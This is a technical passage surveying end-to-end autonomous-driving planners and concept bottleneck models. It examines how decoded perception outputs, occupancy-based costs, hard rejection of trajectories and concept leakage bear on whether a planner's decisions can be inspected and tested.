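where d is the distance from the planned waypoint to the nearest forecast road user and δ is a safety margin. If the margin is 3 metres and the plan passes 2 metres from the pedestrian's forecast position, the penalty is 1, and training pushes the planner towards wider gaps. On the road nothing computes the penalty. A trained VAD can output a path straight through its own forecast of the pedestrian, and no step in the model will reject it.

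*SparseDrive* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does not use a BEV feature. Each road user has a query and an "anchor box" of 11 numbers for position, size, heading and velocity, and each map element has a query and a line of points. The car has its own query, which exchanges information with the road-user queries, the map queries and its own history. The boxes and lines serve as position encodings in these exchanges, so they influence the plan. A decoded estimate of the car's own speed also influences the plan, because the model feeds it into the next frame.

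The ego query starts as an average of the front camera's coarsest features. Sun and colleagues added this bypass to cover obstacles that the perception module cannot detect. If the tracker misses the pedestrian, some information about her may still reach the plan this way, although averaging over the whole image removes most detail about where she is. SparseDrive also discards candidate paths that collide with its decoded forecasts, so the forecasts cannot be removed. The depth head, which stabilises training, appears to be removable. The architecture determines only which routes exist, and researchers have since used interventions to test how much SparseDrive's plan depends on them.

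*DriveTransformer* (Jia, You and colleagues, 2025) puts all the queries into one stack of attention layers. In every layer, the ego query attends to the agent and map queries, to stored queries from earlier frames, and directly to the image features. Heads decode boxes and map points after each layer, and the next layer uses the updated positions. The model uses confidence scores to select which agent and map queries enter the memory, and predicted velocities to adjust the stored positions for movement. It therefore relies on the detection head's outputs throughout its computation. The forecasts seem to be removable, since Jia and colleagues convert them to scene coordinates only to score them. *HiP-AD* (2025) is similar in that its planning queries can attend to every other query at any distance and also sample the images directly.

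*Perception in Plan* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents VeteranAD, whose planner starts from typical trajectories and gathers information at points along them. At each point it reads image features, the BEV feature, agent features and the distance to each agent, which it computes from the agent's decoded position. The model also has a head that decodes a map from the BEV feature, but the planner never reads that map. An engineer could delete the map head without changing the trajectory, but would have to keep the decoded agent positions.

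*UniTeD* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the tightest coupling between perception and planning. It is a diffusion model, which learns to recover clean data from noisy data in several steps. It starts with noisy versions of typical boxes, map lines and ego trajectories, and refines them together. At each step the queries attend to one another and to the images, and the decoded results become the starting point for the next step. If the pedestrian's box scores below a threshold, the model replaces it with fresh noise before continuing. Her provisional box and the plan can therefore affect each other. Only the boxes and lines from the last step come too late to influence the current trajectory.

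In *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026), the readable outputs are scores for candidate trajectories. The model compresses camera features into a small set of latent "register" tokens, from which one decoder generates trajectories and another scores them for safety, comfort and efficiency. These scores affect which trajectory the model selects, but they describe the trajectories and not the pedestrian.

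### Interference between tasks

Training a head and a planner on shared features can make the head less accurate. If the planning loss and the box loss have gradients g_plan and g_box with respect to the encoder's parameters, a small training step of size η changes the box loss by approximately

−η (g_plan · g_box + w ‖g_box‖²)

where w is the weight on the box loss. The second term always reduces the box loss. The first increases it when the gradients point in opposing directions, and if the conflict is strong enough, the boxes get worse while the plan improves. Researchers call this interference negative transfer.

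*Divide and Merge* (Shen, Taş and colleagues, 2025) compares perception before and after developers add forecasting and planning to the training. UniAD's tracking accuracy fell from 0.374 to 0.354, and the number of times it confused one object's identity with another's rose from 816 to 1,381. Its detection score fell only from 0.497 to 0.491, and its maps improved. SparseDrive confused fewer identities, but its tracking accuracy fell from 0.395 to 0.376 and its score for pedestrian crossings from 0.533 to 0.494. Shen and colleagues gave UniAD three frames of input in both stages, because the official recipe cuts the number from five to three, which alone harms perception.

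Their explanation is that one query has to represent both what an object is and how it will move. Tracking requires a pedestrian's position in the next frame, while forecasting requires her motion over the next six seconds, and the same 256 numbers have to encode both along with her appearance. In an attribution analysis of UniAD, fewer of those numbers contributed to classifying objects after the second stage, which is consistent with this explanation. Better evidence comes from adding a separate motion decoder to UniAD, whose motion queries exchange only positions with the object queries. With no other change, this raised tracking accuracy from 0.354 to 0.387.

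The full version of their method also cut UniAD's average planning distance by 20 per cent, but left SparseDrive's unchanged. Shen and colleagues suggest that UniAD benefits more because its planner explicitly uses perception results to avoid collisions. This can't be the whole explanation, since SparseDrive also uses perception results in its check against forecasts.

Weng and colleagues took PARA-Drive's good perception scores as a sign that joint training need not cause negative transfer. However, they compared it with UniAD, which also suffers from negative transfer, and not with a version trained on perception alone. In a safety case, test results for a head apply only to the weights that were tested, because retraining the planner can change the detector through their shared features, even if the planner never uses the detector's boxes. In a modular stack, a developer can retrain the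 planner and keep the detector's old test results.

### The designs compared

In the table below, every latent feature that the planner takes as input bypasses the readable boxes and maps. The last column lists routes that also bypass the object and map queries.

| Design | Decoded outputs that affect the plan | Latent features the planner reads | Bypasses around object and map queries |
|---|---|---|---|
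| UniAD | Occupancy, through the optimiser; box positions, headings and scores, through earlier modules | Ego query, BEV feature | BEV feature, car's status |
| PARA-Drive | None | BEV feature | BEV feature, car's status (optional) |
| VAD | Positions of agents and map elements | Agent and map queries | Car's status (optional) |
| SparseDrive | Boxes, map lines, forecasts, car's estimated speed | Agent and map queries, stored ego queries | Averaged front-camera feature |
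| DriveTransformer | Positions, velocities and confidence scores | Agent, map and stored queries, image features | Image features, car's status |
| VeteranAD | Agent positions, as distances | Agent, BEV and image features | BEV and image features |
| UniTeD | Boxes, map lines and confidence scores from earlier denoising steps | Agent, map and stored queries, image features | Image features |

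## Planners that score trajectories against predicted occupancy

In UniAD and PARA-Drive, a network computes the waypoints directly. Other end-to-end planners, starting with a 2019 design from Uber and the University of Toronto, generate many possible trajectories, score each one and select the one with the best score. If the score depends partly on the model's predicted occupancy, a readable output helps determine which trajectory the car follows, whereas UniAD's optimiser only adjusts a finished plan.

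### Planning as selection

The planner starts with a set 𝒯 of candidate trajectories that the car is physically able to follow. Each candidate τ has a position τₜ for every future time step t, and the function cₜ gives the cost of being at that position at that time. The planner adds up the costs along each candidate and takes the minimum:

τ* = argmin_{τ∈𝒯} Σₜ cₜ(τₜ)

An exact search over all feasible trajectories would take too long, so the planner scores a sample of them. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021; first presented in 2019) builds each sampled trajectory from a curve and a constant acceleration between −5 and 5 m/s². *MP3* (Casas, Sadat and Urtasun, 2021) uses steering and acceleration patterns from about 150 hours of human driving, choosing those that began in a state similar to the car's.

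Nobody can label the correct cost of a patch of road, so the model learns from comparisons with human driving. Zeng and colleagues use a max-margin loss, which for one recorded scene is

L = maxᵢ Σₜ [ĉₜ − cₜⁱ + dₜⁱ + γₜⁱ]₊

Here ĉₜ is the cost of the human driver's position at time t, cₜⁱ is the cost of the i-th sampled alternative, and dₜⁱ is the distance between the two positions. The constant γₜⁱ applies only when the alternative breaks a traffic rule or hits another vehicle, and the brackets turn negative values into zero. The loss is therefore zero only when the human path has a lower cost than every alternative by at least dₜⁱ + γₜⁱ at each time step.

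Suppose the human driver braked behind a stopped car, and one alternative trajectory is 2 metres further ahead at that moment and hits the car. If γ is 3, the alternative's cost should be at least 5 higher than the human path's. If it is only 1 higher, this time step adds 4 to the loss, and training widens the gap.

### A cost volume learned beside the detections

The Neural Motion Planner (NMP) of Zeng and colleagues computes one set of features from laser scans and a detailed map and passes it to two heads. One head decodes boxes around vehicles and forecasts their positions. The other produces a cost volume, a stack of top-down grids giving the cost of each location at half-second intervals over three seconds. The planner uses only the cost volume, so the boxes are accompanying outputs, as in the common-cause diagram.

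An engineer can display the cost volume as a coloured map and see which places the planner will avoid. But a high cost has no defined meaning. It might reflect a vehicle, a lane boundary or a place where human drivers rarely went.

The outputs of the two heads can also conflict. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020), which shares three authors with NMP, warns that NMP's planner "might ignore detections or motion forecasts". The pedestrian at the van is an extreme case, because NMP's detection head detects only vehicles and never outputs a box for her. Whether the car avoids her depends entirely on what the cost volume has learned from human driving.

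The ablations suggest that the detections contributed little to avoiding collisions. When Zeng and colleagues trained the model without perception labels or the penalty γ, 1.42 per cent of its plans collided within three seconds. Adding the perception labels changed this to 1.40 per cent. Adding γ as well lowered it to 0.78 per cent, while detection accuracy stayed the same. Applying γ during training still required data on where other vehicles had been, but that data shaped the cost volume directly, not through the predicted boxes.

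The paper also includes a planner with a readable cost. It uses the same sampling method as NMP but assigns a cost of 255 to the area inside a detected object's box, a low cost to roads the car could take and 100 to everywhere else. Its collision rate was 2.21 per cent, nearly three times NMP's. This result does not show that readable costs must perform badly, because the formula was crude, with only three cost levels.

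*Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) applied the same idea to cameras. It learns a cost map, whose values also have no stated meaning, and turns the costs of template trajectories into probabilities. Training makes the human driver's trajectory more likely.

### Occupancy as an explicit cost

P3, the planner that Sadat and colleagues developed in response to NMP, calculates its safety cost from predicted occupancy with a fixed formula:

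f_o(τ) = Σₜ Σ_c [w_c · o_c(τ, t, 0) + w_cv · o_c(τ, t, λ) · v(τ, t)]

The term o_c(τ, t, 0) is the highest probability of occupancy by a road user of class c among the cells under the car's outline at time t. In the second term, λ widens the outline by a safety margin and v is the car's speed. The first term penalises driving through space that is probably occupied, and the second penalises driving fast near it.

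P3 predicts separate occupancy layers for pedestrians, cyclists and several kinds of vehicle, such as oncoming and stationary vehicles. It also predicts layers for road users who are hidden from view, so it can assign some probability to a pedestrian behind a van before she appears. The other terms in its cost function cover lane and road boundaries, traffic lights, stop signs, speed limits, comfort, progress and the route. Every term has a stated meaning, and the only parts of the cost function that training adjusts are the weights.

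Sadat and colleagues keep those weights above zero. The safety cost multiplies them by probabilities and speeds, so a higher predicted probability that a pedestrian occupies a cell can never lower the cost of a trajectory through it. NMP's architecture does not guarantee this.

P3's planner receives information about other road users only through predicted occupancy, and it doesn't receive the sensor features. It gets the map, the route, the state of the traffic lights and the car's own motion from other sources. The planner can therefore be tested separately, as in a modular stack. For example, an engineer can place an invented pedestrian in an empty occupancy grid and calculate by hand how the cost of each candidate trajectory changes.

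Scoring trajectories against predicted occupancy also avoids a detector's cut-off, such as UniAD's threshold of 0.4 for new objects. In P3, a cell with an occupancy probability of 0.38 still worsens the score of a trajectory that passes through it.

MP3 extends this approach to driving without a detailed map. It predicts the drivable area, lanes, intersections and route, and scores trajectories against those predictions. The penalty for leaving the road, for example, is the highest probability, among the cells under the car, that the cell is not drivable. It obtains future occupancy by moving present occupancy across the grid:

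p(Oₜ₊₁,ᵢ) = 1 − Πⱼ (1 − p(Fⱼ→ᵢ))

Here p(Fⱼ→ᵢ) is the probability that cell j is occupied now and that its contents move to cell i. If the pedestrian's current cell has a probability of 0.8, and the model assigns a 0.75 probability to her moving from there to a particular cell in the lane, the lane cell gets 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. This keeps the forecasts consistent with the present, but if the model assigns no probability to a pedestrian now, she cannot appear in a later grid.

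The two planners also differ in how training affects the grid's meaning. Sadat and colleagues train P3 end to end, so the planning loss also changes the occupancy network. Training could then raise the predicted occupancy of an unoccupied puddle because human drivers steer around it. The fixed formula limits this distortion because it responds only to higher or lower probabilities. It could not read other information encoded in the grid, such as the colour of someone's coat. Casas and colleagues avoid this distortion by freezing MP3's map and occupancy networks before they fit the planner's weights.

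### The evidence for explicit costs

Sadat and colleagues compared P3 with NMP and with an earlier planner that had readable costs but relied on separately trained forecasts.

| Planner | Collisions within 3 s (%) | Collisions within 5 s (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NMP | 0.72 | 5.22 |
| Readable costs, separately trained forecasts | 0.40 | 2.94 |
| P3 | 0.17 | 1.78 |

"Perceive, Predict, and Plan" suggests that P3 did better than NMP because its planner uses the perception outputs consistently. Other differences may have contributed, since NMP looks up the cost at the car's centre while P3 checks the car's whole outline. The planner in the middle row of the table supports the paper's explanation, because it also collided less often than NMP despite having no joint training. Its five-second collision rate fell further, from 2.94 to 2.36 per cent, when its forecasts were converted into an occupancy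 grid.

P3 collided in 9.8 per cent of 80 simulated scenes in which one or two initially hidden vehicles drove into the car's path. A version that planned against forecast trajectories collided in 18.5 per cent.

Casas and colleagues tested MP3 and NMP in 164 difficult closed-loop scenarios. MP3 completed 74 per cent without colliding or leaving the road or route, and NMP completed 23 per cent. NMP received no navigation command, so this comparison is unfair to it. A version of NMP that received one completed 21 per cent, while MP3 completed 68 per cent with the same command. MP3 drove 1,037 metres per collision, and NMP drove 332.

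Two of MP3's ablations help show whether the planner's decisions depend on the readable outputs. The first gave the planner the true map and route in place of the predicted ones and refitted only the planner's weights. The success rate rose to 85 per cent and the car never left its route, so these outputs do influence the driving. The second compared a grid trained on motion alone with one trained on future occupancy as well. Adding occupancy raised the distance per collision from 546 to 1,037 metres. Since the planner receives information about road users only through the grid, a better grid is the likely reason.

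The ablations also show that one readable cost can outweigh another. With the true map and route, the distance per collision fell to 685 metres, and with no route prediction it rose to 1,614. Casas and colleagues explain that leaving the route is sometimes the easiest way to avoid a collision. A planner that adds up its costs may therefore choose a trajectory with more occupancy risk to stay on the route.

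These results are compatible with the PARA-Drive experiment, in which a planner that received only decoded occupancy did much worse than one that received the matching queries. The planner given only occupancy was a network with no map, and it had to learn how occupied cells should affect its trajectory. P3 and MP3 combine occupancy with road and route information in a formula that already penalizes trajectories through occupied cells.

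The evidence for P3 and MP3 also comes from overlapping teams at one company, who compared their designs with their own earlier work. *ST-P3* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out that the datasets and baselines used in this work were never released, so outside researchers cannot repeat the comparisons.

### Free terms and corrections after selection

ST-P3, a camera-based planner, scores trajectories using readable penalties for occupied cells, following too closely and distance from the lane lines, along with a learned cost volume like NMP's. A small recurrent network then adjusts the selected trajectory's waypoints using features from the front camera, partly so that the car can respond to traffic lights.

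This adjustment can compensate for poor perception. In their paper's supplement, Hu, Chen and colleagues describe a simulated car that drifts from the lane centre, where its predicted map becomes inaccurate. They write that a planner relying on the map costs would generally go off course, but that the adjustment brings the car back. As in UniAD, the bypass makes the log less complete, because the logged costs belong to the selected trajectory and the car follows the adjusted one.

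| Planner | Cost terms with a stated meaning | Free learned terms |
|---|---|---|
| NMP | None | The entire cost volume |
| P3 | Occupancy, traffic rules, comfort, route, progress | None |
| MP3 | Occupancy, headway, predicted road and lanes, route, comfort | None |
| ST-P3 | Occupancy, headway, distance from lane lines | Cost volume, plus the adjustment after selection |

A free term can change the decision. Suppose the car has three options as the pedestrian steps out from behind the van. Each option's cost is the occupancy along its path plus a penalty for discomfort and delay. Only the path straight ahead crosses the pedestrian's cell, which contributes 0.60 of that path's 0.67 occupancy cost.

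| Option | Occupancy + penalty | Total | Total if her cell falls to 0.20 | Total with a free term of −0.30 on going straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.67 + 0 | 0.67 | **0.27** | **0.37** |
| Slow down | 0.12 + 0.30 | **0.42** | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Swerve | 0.22 + 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

With the original costs, the car slows down. If the predicted probability in the pedestrian's cell falls from 0.60 to 0.20, going straight has the lowest cost. An engineer can then find the cause in the log, where the grid shows a low probability in the cell where a person was standing. The engineer can also calculate how large an error would change the decision. Here, the car slows down as long as the probability in the pedestrian's cell stays above 0.35.

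In the last column, the occupancy grid is as accurate as before, but the car drives at her. An unconstrained learned term lowers the cost of going straight by 0.30, more than the 0.25 needed to change the planner's choice. The log would contain the −0.30, but no specification defines when that value is wrong. Testing the occupancy head more thoroughly would not reveal the problem either.

### What hard rejection guarantees

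A planner can prevent this by rejecting occupied paths before it compares costs. Let ε be the highest acceptable probability of occupancy, and let 𝒜 contain only the candidates that stay below it:

𝒜 = {τ ∈ 𝒯 : Oₜ,ᵢ < ε for every checked time t and every cell i under the car}

τ* = argmin_{τ∈𝒜} f(τ)

The chosen trajectory belongs to 𝒜, so it never covers a cell with a predicted occupancy of ε or more at a checked time, whatever terms the cost f contains. With ε set at 0.5, going straight is excluded because it covers the pedestrian's cell, and a free term of −0.30 or even −1,000 does not change that.

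P3, MP3 and ST-P3 lack this guarantee because they penalise paths through occupied cells instead of rejecting them outright. A large enough penalty would have the same effect, but only if the other terms were bounded. If those terms can favour one candidate over another by at most B, a path with a collision penalty greater than B always scores worse than a path with no collision penalty.

Even hard rejection works only on the occupancy that the model predicts. If the model misses the pedestrian completely, the path through her passes the check. The limit ε also brings back the cut-off that Sadat and colleagues wanted to avoid, since a cell with a predicted occupancy of 0.38 has no effect when the limit is 0.5. A planner can reduce this problem by rejecting paths above the limit and still penalizing occupancy below it.

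Planners can also miss collisions that would happen between checks. P3 and MP3 predict occupancy every half second. At 50 km/h, a car travels 6.9 metres in that time, so the outline of a car 4.5 metres long leaves about 2.4 metres uncovered between one prediction and the next. Without a safety margin or intermediate checks, a path through a pedestrian standing in that stretch would pass the collision check.

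The guarantee also extends only as far as the planning horizon. ST-P3 predicts two seconds ahead, in which a car at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres. If a pedestrian is standing 30 metres ahead, the car can continue at that speed without a predicted collision and end the two seconds about 2 metres from her. A short horizon can miss many collisions: in the P3 experiments, NMP's collision rate was about seven times as high over five seconds as over three.

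Sometimes no candidate is acceptable. NMP never samples braking harder than 5 m/s², and at that rate a car travelling at 30 km/h needs 6.9 metres to stop. On dry tarmac, a car can often brake at about 8 m/s² and stop in 4.3 metres. If the pedestrian appears 6 metres ahead, every straight candidate hits her, although the car could stop in time by braking harder. Falsely predicted occupancy across the whole road could also eliminate every candidate. The planner then needs a fallback such as maximum braking, and this fallback requires its own safety argument because it lies outside 𝒜.

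### Learned scores in newer planners

Later planners have kept the selection step but often calculate the scores inside the network. SparseDrive is a partial exception because it checks candidates against its decoded forecasts. This check comes close to hard rejection, but it cannot protect a pedestrian whom the model has not detected. In *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026) also object that such rescoring applies only to a limited set of trajectories that the network already favours. If none of them brakes in time, rescoring cannot add one that does.

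*QuAD* (2024) is closer to P3. Its planner queries predicted occupancy at particular points in space and time, and the paper reports that it drives more safely and makes more progress than object-based planners and earlier occupancy-based ones.

Hydra-MDP, a 2024 design from NVIDIA, and its successors use learned scores instead. During training, a rule-based evaluator scores each candidate trajectory against the recorded scene, for example on whether it collides, stays on the road and makes progress. Separate heads learn to predict these scores from the model's features. The register-based model in the previous section also uses learned scores.

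A scorer's inputs on the road determine whether it still calculates the safety metric from something an engineer can inspect. Let M(τ, B) be a metric that checks trajectory τ against the true boxes B, and let z be the model's latent features. Training makes a learned score s(τ, z) approximate M(τ, B). The true boxes exist only in the training data, so on the road the car calculates only s(τ, z). The scorer may have learned to locate a pedestrian and measure the gap, or it may rely on other patterns that usually accompany a collision. Engineers can't tell which from its accuracy on recorded scenes.

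An explicit planner would score each trajectory τ by calculating M(τ, B̂), where B̂ is the set of boxes the model predicts. Deleting the pedestrian's box from B̂ would then change the score of every trajectory that hits her. The deletion would not affect the scores from a learned scorer that receives only z.

The learned score is still more useful as evidence than NMP's cost, because it is a constraining output with a stated meaning and engineers can compare it with the true metric on labelled scenes. But it describes a whole trajectory in a whole scene, so engineers must test it on combinations of pedestrians and traffic, and can't reduce the number of tests by testing each separately.

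Selection also makes rare scoring errors more important. Suppose 100 candidates would hit the pedestrian and the scorer has a 1 per cent chance of rating each one safe. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Errors on similar trajectories are usually correlated, so the real figure could be much lower. But because the planner selects the trajectory with the best score, it may choose a dangerous one that was mistakenly scored as good. An average error across all candidates can conceal this risk.

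Abouelazm and colleagues' planner also learns a cost for each candidate from latent features. Collisions and departures from the road increase the margin in its training loss, much as γ does in NMP. At inference, the cost head receives tokens that summarise possible futures of the scene, not an occupancy grid. The planner blends the controls of similar low-cost candidates and does not score the blended trajectory.

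Abouelazm and colleagues call this an interpretable cost interface, which is accurate in the sense that each candidate has a visible cost at each time step. An outside source, such as a traffic-rule monitor, can also override those costs:

C_repair = (1 − E) · C + E · C_max

E is 1 at positions the source marks as unsafe and 0 elsewhere. Where E is 1, the cost rises to its maximum regardless of what the network predicted. An occupancy prediction could supply E and would then influence the plan. But the planner by default averages the cost over time, so the override is weaker than rejecting the trajectory. On a scale from 0 to 1, a six-step trajectory with a cost of 0.1 at five steps and an overridden cost of 1 at the sixth averages 0.25, which is still lower than the average for a trajectory with a cost of 0.3 at every step and no unsafe positions.

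## Concept bottlenecks and information leakage

The planners in P3 and MP3 receive information about other road users only through predicted occupancy. Researchers outside driving have studied this design in general, where a network must base its decision on quantities that people named in advance. Their experiments on X-rays, handwritten digits and bird photographs show that these quantities can be accurate and still carry information unrelated to their names, even when the decision uses nothing else.

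### The concept bottleneck model

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a model with two stages. The function g maps an input x, such as a knee X-ray, to a list of concepts, such as "bone spurs" or "narrow joint space". The function f maps those concepts to the decision, here a grade for the severity of arthritis:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Because f receives only ĉ, its decision depends entirely on the predicted concepts. A driving version might predict "pedestrian in lane" and "light is red" from camera images, then compute a braking command from those values. A soft concept is a number, usually a probability such as 0.91, and a hard concept is a yes or no.

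Developers can train the two stages in three ways:

- Independent training fits g to concept labels and fits f to the true concepts, so f first encounters predicted concepts when the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to g's predictions.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising L_y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_c(g(x), c), where L_y is the error of the decision, L_c is the error of the concepts, and λ sets how much concept errors count.

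MP3, with its frozen map and occupancy networks, resembles the sequential version, and P3 resembles the joint version.

Koh and colleagues tested concept bottlenecks on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes. On the X-rays, the bottleneck models matched or slightly beat a standard network. On the birds, the joint model misidentified 19.9 per cent of the photographs and the other two bottleneck models about 24 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for the standard network. A network that predicted the attributes through auxiliary heads had the lowest error, 16.2 per cent, but Koh and colleagues point out that editing its predicted attributes does not change the species it names. The network computes both from shared features, as in the common-cause diagram.

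A bottleneck lets a person correct a concept's value while the model is in use. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can set its value to zero and rerun f. Koh and colleagues simulated this by substituting true values. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Nobody has time to make such corrections in a moving car, but an engineer can make them on a recorded scene.

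The bottleneck can also help when test conditions differ from training conditions. Koh and colleagues gave each bird species its own type of background during training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network's error rate was 62.7 per cent and the joint bottleneck's was 48.2 per cent. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so during training the attribute appeared against many backgrounds and the model was less likely to associate it with any one of them.

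One of their X-ray models, a joint model with λ at only 0.01, unexpectedly had slightly higher error when it received the true concepts instead of its own predictions.

### How extra information gets through

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models to grade X-rays using a single concept each. One concept gives little information about the grade, so these models should have done badly. A model given only the true value of the tenth concept had an error of 0.80. The jointly trained model with the same single concept had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 for joint training with all ten. Its concept output therefore contained far more information than the concept it was named after, and Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that "there is no concept bottleneck" in such a model. Independently trained models had errors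 about as high as expected from the true concepts.

They also traced which parts of a photograph influenced the prediction of each bird attribute. The prediction of "wing pattern" depended on the entire bird, even after independent training. This evidence is weaker because, as they acknowledge, the tracing methods may not suit concept bottlenecks.

Separate training does not always prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict the probabilities of two concepts for handwritten digits, "is a four" and "is a five". They then froze it and trained a second network to decide from those two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. The data contained no fours or fives, so both concepts were always false and the second network should have been right 50 per cent of the time, but it was right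 69 per cent of the time.

This happens because a soft concept measures how close an input lies to the boundary between yes and no. A nine usually looks more like a four than a zero does, so it may receive a slightly higher probability of being a four, although both probabilities are low and both digits are correctly classified as not a four. The second network learned to use these differences.

Mahinpei and colleagues also built a task with three independent yes-or-no facts, where the answer was yes if at least two were true. They gave a jointly trained bottleneck model concepts for only two of the facts. In half of all cases exactly one of those two is true, and the answer then depends entirely on the third. A network given the actual values of the two facts ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 87.5 per cent of the time, as expected. The bottleneck model did so 99.9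 per cent of the time, because its two concept values also encoded the missing fact. Adding a spare, unlabelled slot for that fact did not prevent leakage into the named concepts, and forcing the concept values to be uncorrelated did not stop leakage in a similar digit experiment.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared soft and hard concepts on the same bird photographs. Its concept score counts a photograph as correct only if the model gets all 112 attributes right.

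| Model | All attributes right (%) | Species right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, each attribute predicted from the earlier ones | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The model with λ = 0.01 identified the species correctly in 82.1 per cent of cases, although it almost never got every attribute right. But the concept score is strict, because one wrong attribute counts as a failure. Koh and colleagues measured an average error of about 3 per cent per attribute in a joint model with the same λ. If errors at that rate were independent, all 112 attributes would be right only about 3 per cent of the time. Correcting the attributes gives better evidence of leakage. When Havasi and colleagues supplied the true attributes, the hard models improved, but the soft joint models still made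 mistakes because the correction had erased the extra information they relied on.

### A pedestrian at 0.91 and at 0.97

Suppose a planner receives a single soft concept, "pedestrian in lane". After joint training, the value is 0.91 for a pedestrian who is standing still and 0.97 for one who is walking across. Anything above 0.5 means yes, so both values are correct. The human drivers in the training data braked hard for people standing in the lane and only lightly for people who would soon have left it. The planner has therefore learned to decelerate at

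a = 50 × (0.98 − ĉ) m/s²

This gives 3.5 m/s² for the standing pedestrian and 0.5 m/s² for the walking one. At 30 km/h, the car stops for the standing pedestrian in 9.9 metres.

The concept loss penalizes this code only slightly. With the usual logarithmic loss, a value of 0.91 gives a loss of 0.094 and a value of 0.97 gives 0.030. At a λ of 0.01, the difference adds about 0.0006 to the joint loss, so the code lowers the joint loss if it reduces the braking error by more than that.

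The code is also fragile. If glare raises the standing pedestrian's value from 0.91 to 0.96, the concept is still correct, with higher confidence, but the car now decelerates at 1.0 m/s² and needs 34.7 metres to stop. A test of the concept's accuracy would not reveal the problem. If an engineer "corrected" the value to exactly 1, the formula would give a deceleration of −1 m/s², so the car would accelerate.

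Rounding the concept to yes or no stops this leak, since the value is then the same for both pedestrians. But the planner must now brake equally for both. If the two cases are equally common and training minimises the squared error, it will learn to brake at 2.0 m/s². The car would then hit a standing pedestrian 15 metres ahead at about 11 km/h, and it would brake for the walking pedestrian four times as hard as the human drivers did.

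Developers can recover the distinction by labelling another concept, "pedestrian is walking", and passing it to the planner as a separate yes or no. Engineers could then see from the log why the car braked lightly, and test how often that value is wrong.

The hard models of Havasi and colleagues draw yes-or-no values at random according to the predicted probabilities, rather than simply rounding them. They do this 200 times and average the resulting decisions. If "yes" means braking at 2.0 m/s² and "no" means no braking, the two pedestrians would produce average decelerations of 1.82 and 1.94 m/s². The probability still affects the decision, but only as a measure of confidence, because the decision stage was trained on true values and so couldn't learn to use other information encoded in the probabilities.

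The bird models were less accurate with hard concepts, at 79.5 per cent against 82.7 for the best soft model. Predicting each attribute from the earlier ones recovered most of the loss, but by the reported times, training took about five times as long as for a soft model. The nearest comparison for driving is the PARA-Drive experiment, in which planners did much worse with decoded outputs than with the matching queries. Those decoded outputs carried more information than yes-or-no concepts, so a strictly hard interface might do even worse, unless developers chose its concepts with planning in mind.

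Even rounding concept values to yes or no doesn't fully prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless hard concepts, chosen at random, could together capture much of the structure of the digit images. Twenty yes-or-no values have about a million combinations, and a learned planner may respond to a combination in ways that nobody would guess from the names of the individual concepts.

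### Measuring leakage and reducing it

Leakage does not lower a model's accuracy, which makes it hard to notice. Recent measures therefore compare predicted concepts with true ones. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets out two definitions in terms of mutual information, I(A; B), the amount that knowing A reduces uncertainty about B:

task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

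inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

Cᵢ is the true concept, Ĉᵢ is the model's version of it, Cⱼ is another concept, and Y is the correct decision. Suppose every scene in a set has a pedestrian in the lane, but half call for hard braking and half for light braking. Cᵢ is "yes" in every scene, so it provides no information about how hard to brake. Ĉᵢ is 0.91 in one half and 0.97 in the other, so it provides one bit of information about Y, all of it leakage.

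Mutual information is difficult to estimate when concepts are continuous or have many dimensions. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, a 2025 paper, replaces it with a practical test. Two simple linear classifiers try to predict the decision from the first ℓ concepts, one from the model's values and the other from the true ones. The measure adds up the model's advantage over all k subsets:

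gap_ℓ = F₁(predicted concepts) − F₁(true concepts)

LEAK = (1 / kZ) Σ_ℓ max(gap_ℓ, 0)

F₁ is a common accuracy score and Z rescales the result. A value close to 1 indicates heavy leakage. A linear classifier would detect the pedestrian code, since a single cut-off between 0.91 and 0.97 separates the two cases, but it could miss a more complicated code that a deep planner can decode. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) likewise found that the choice of classifier affected the stability of their information-based measure, which they tested mainly on synthetic data.

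*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both kinds of measure, task and inter-concept, to four designs. An ordinary concept bottleneck had a task leakage of 0.052. A version that represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number had 0.098, and a probabilistic version had 0.108. The fourth design had only 0.002, but this is because it predicts its answer from the image and not from its concepts. These figures come from a single training run, so the ranking of the first three may not hold. The fourth result shows that low leakage is valuable only if the decision depends on the concepts. PARA-Drive's planner, for example, does not use the boxes, so low leakage in them would not be valuable.

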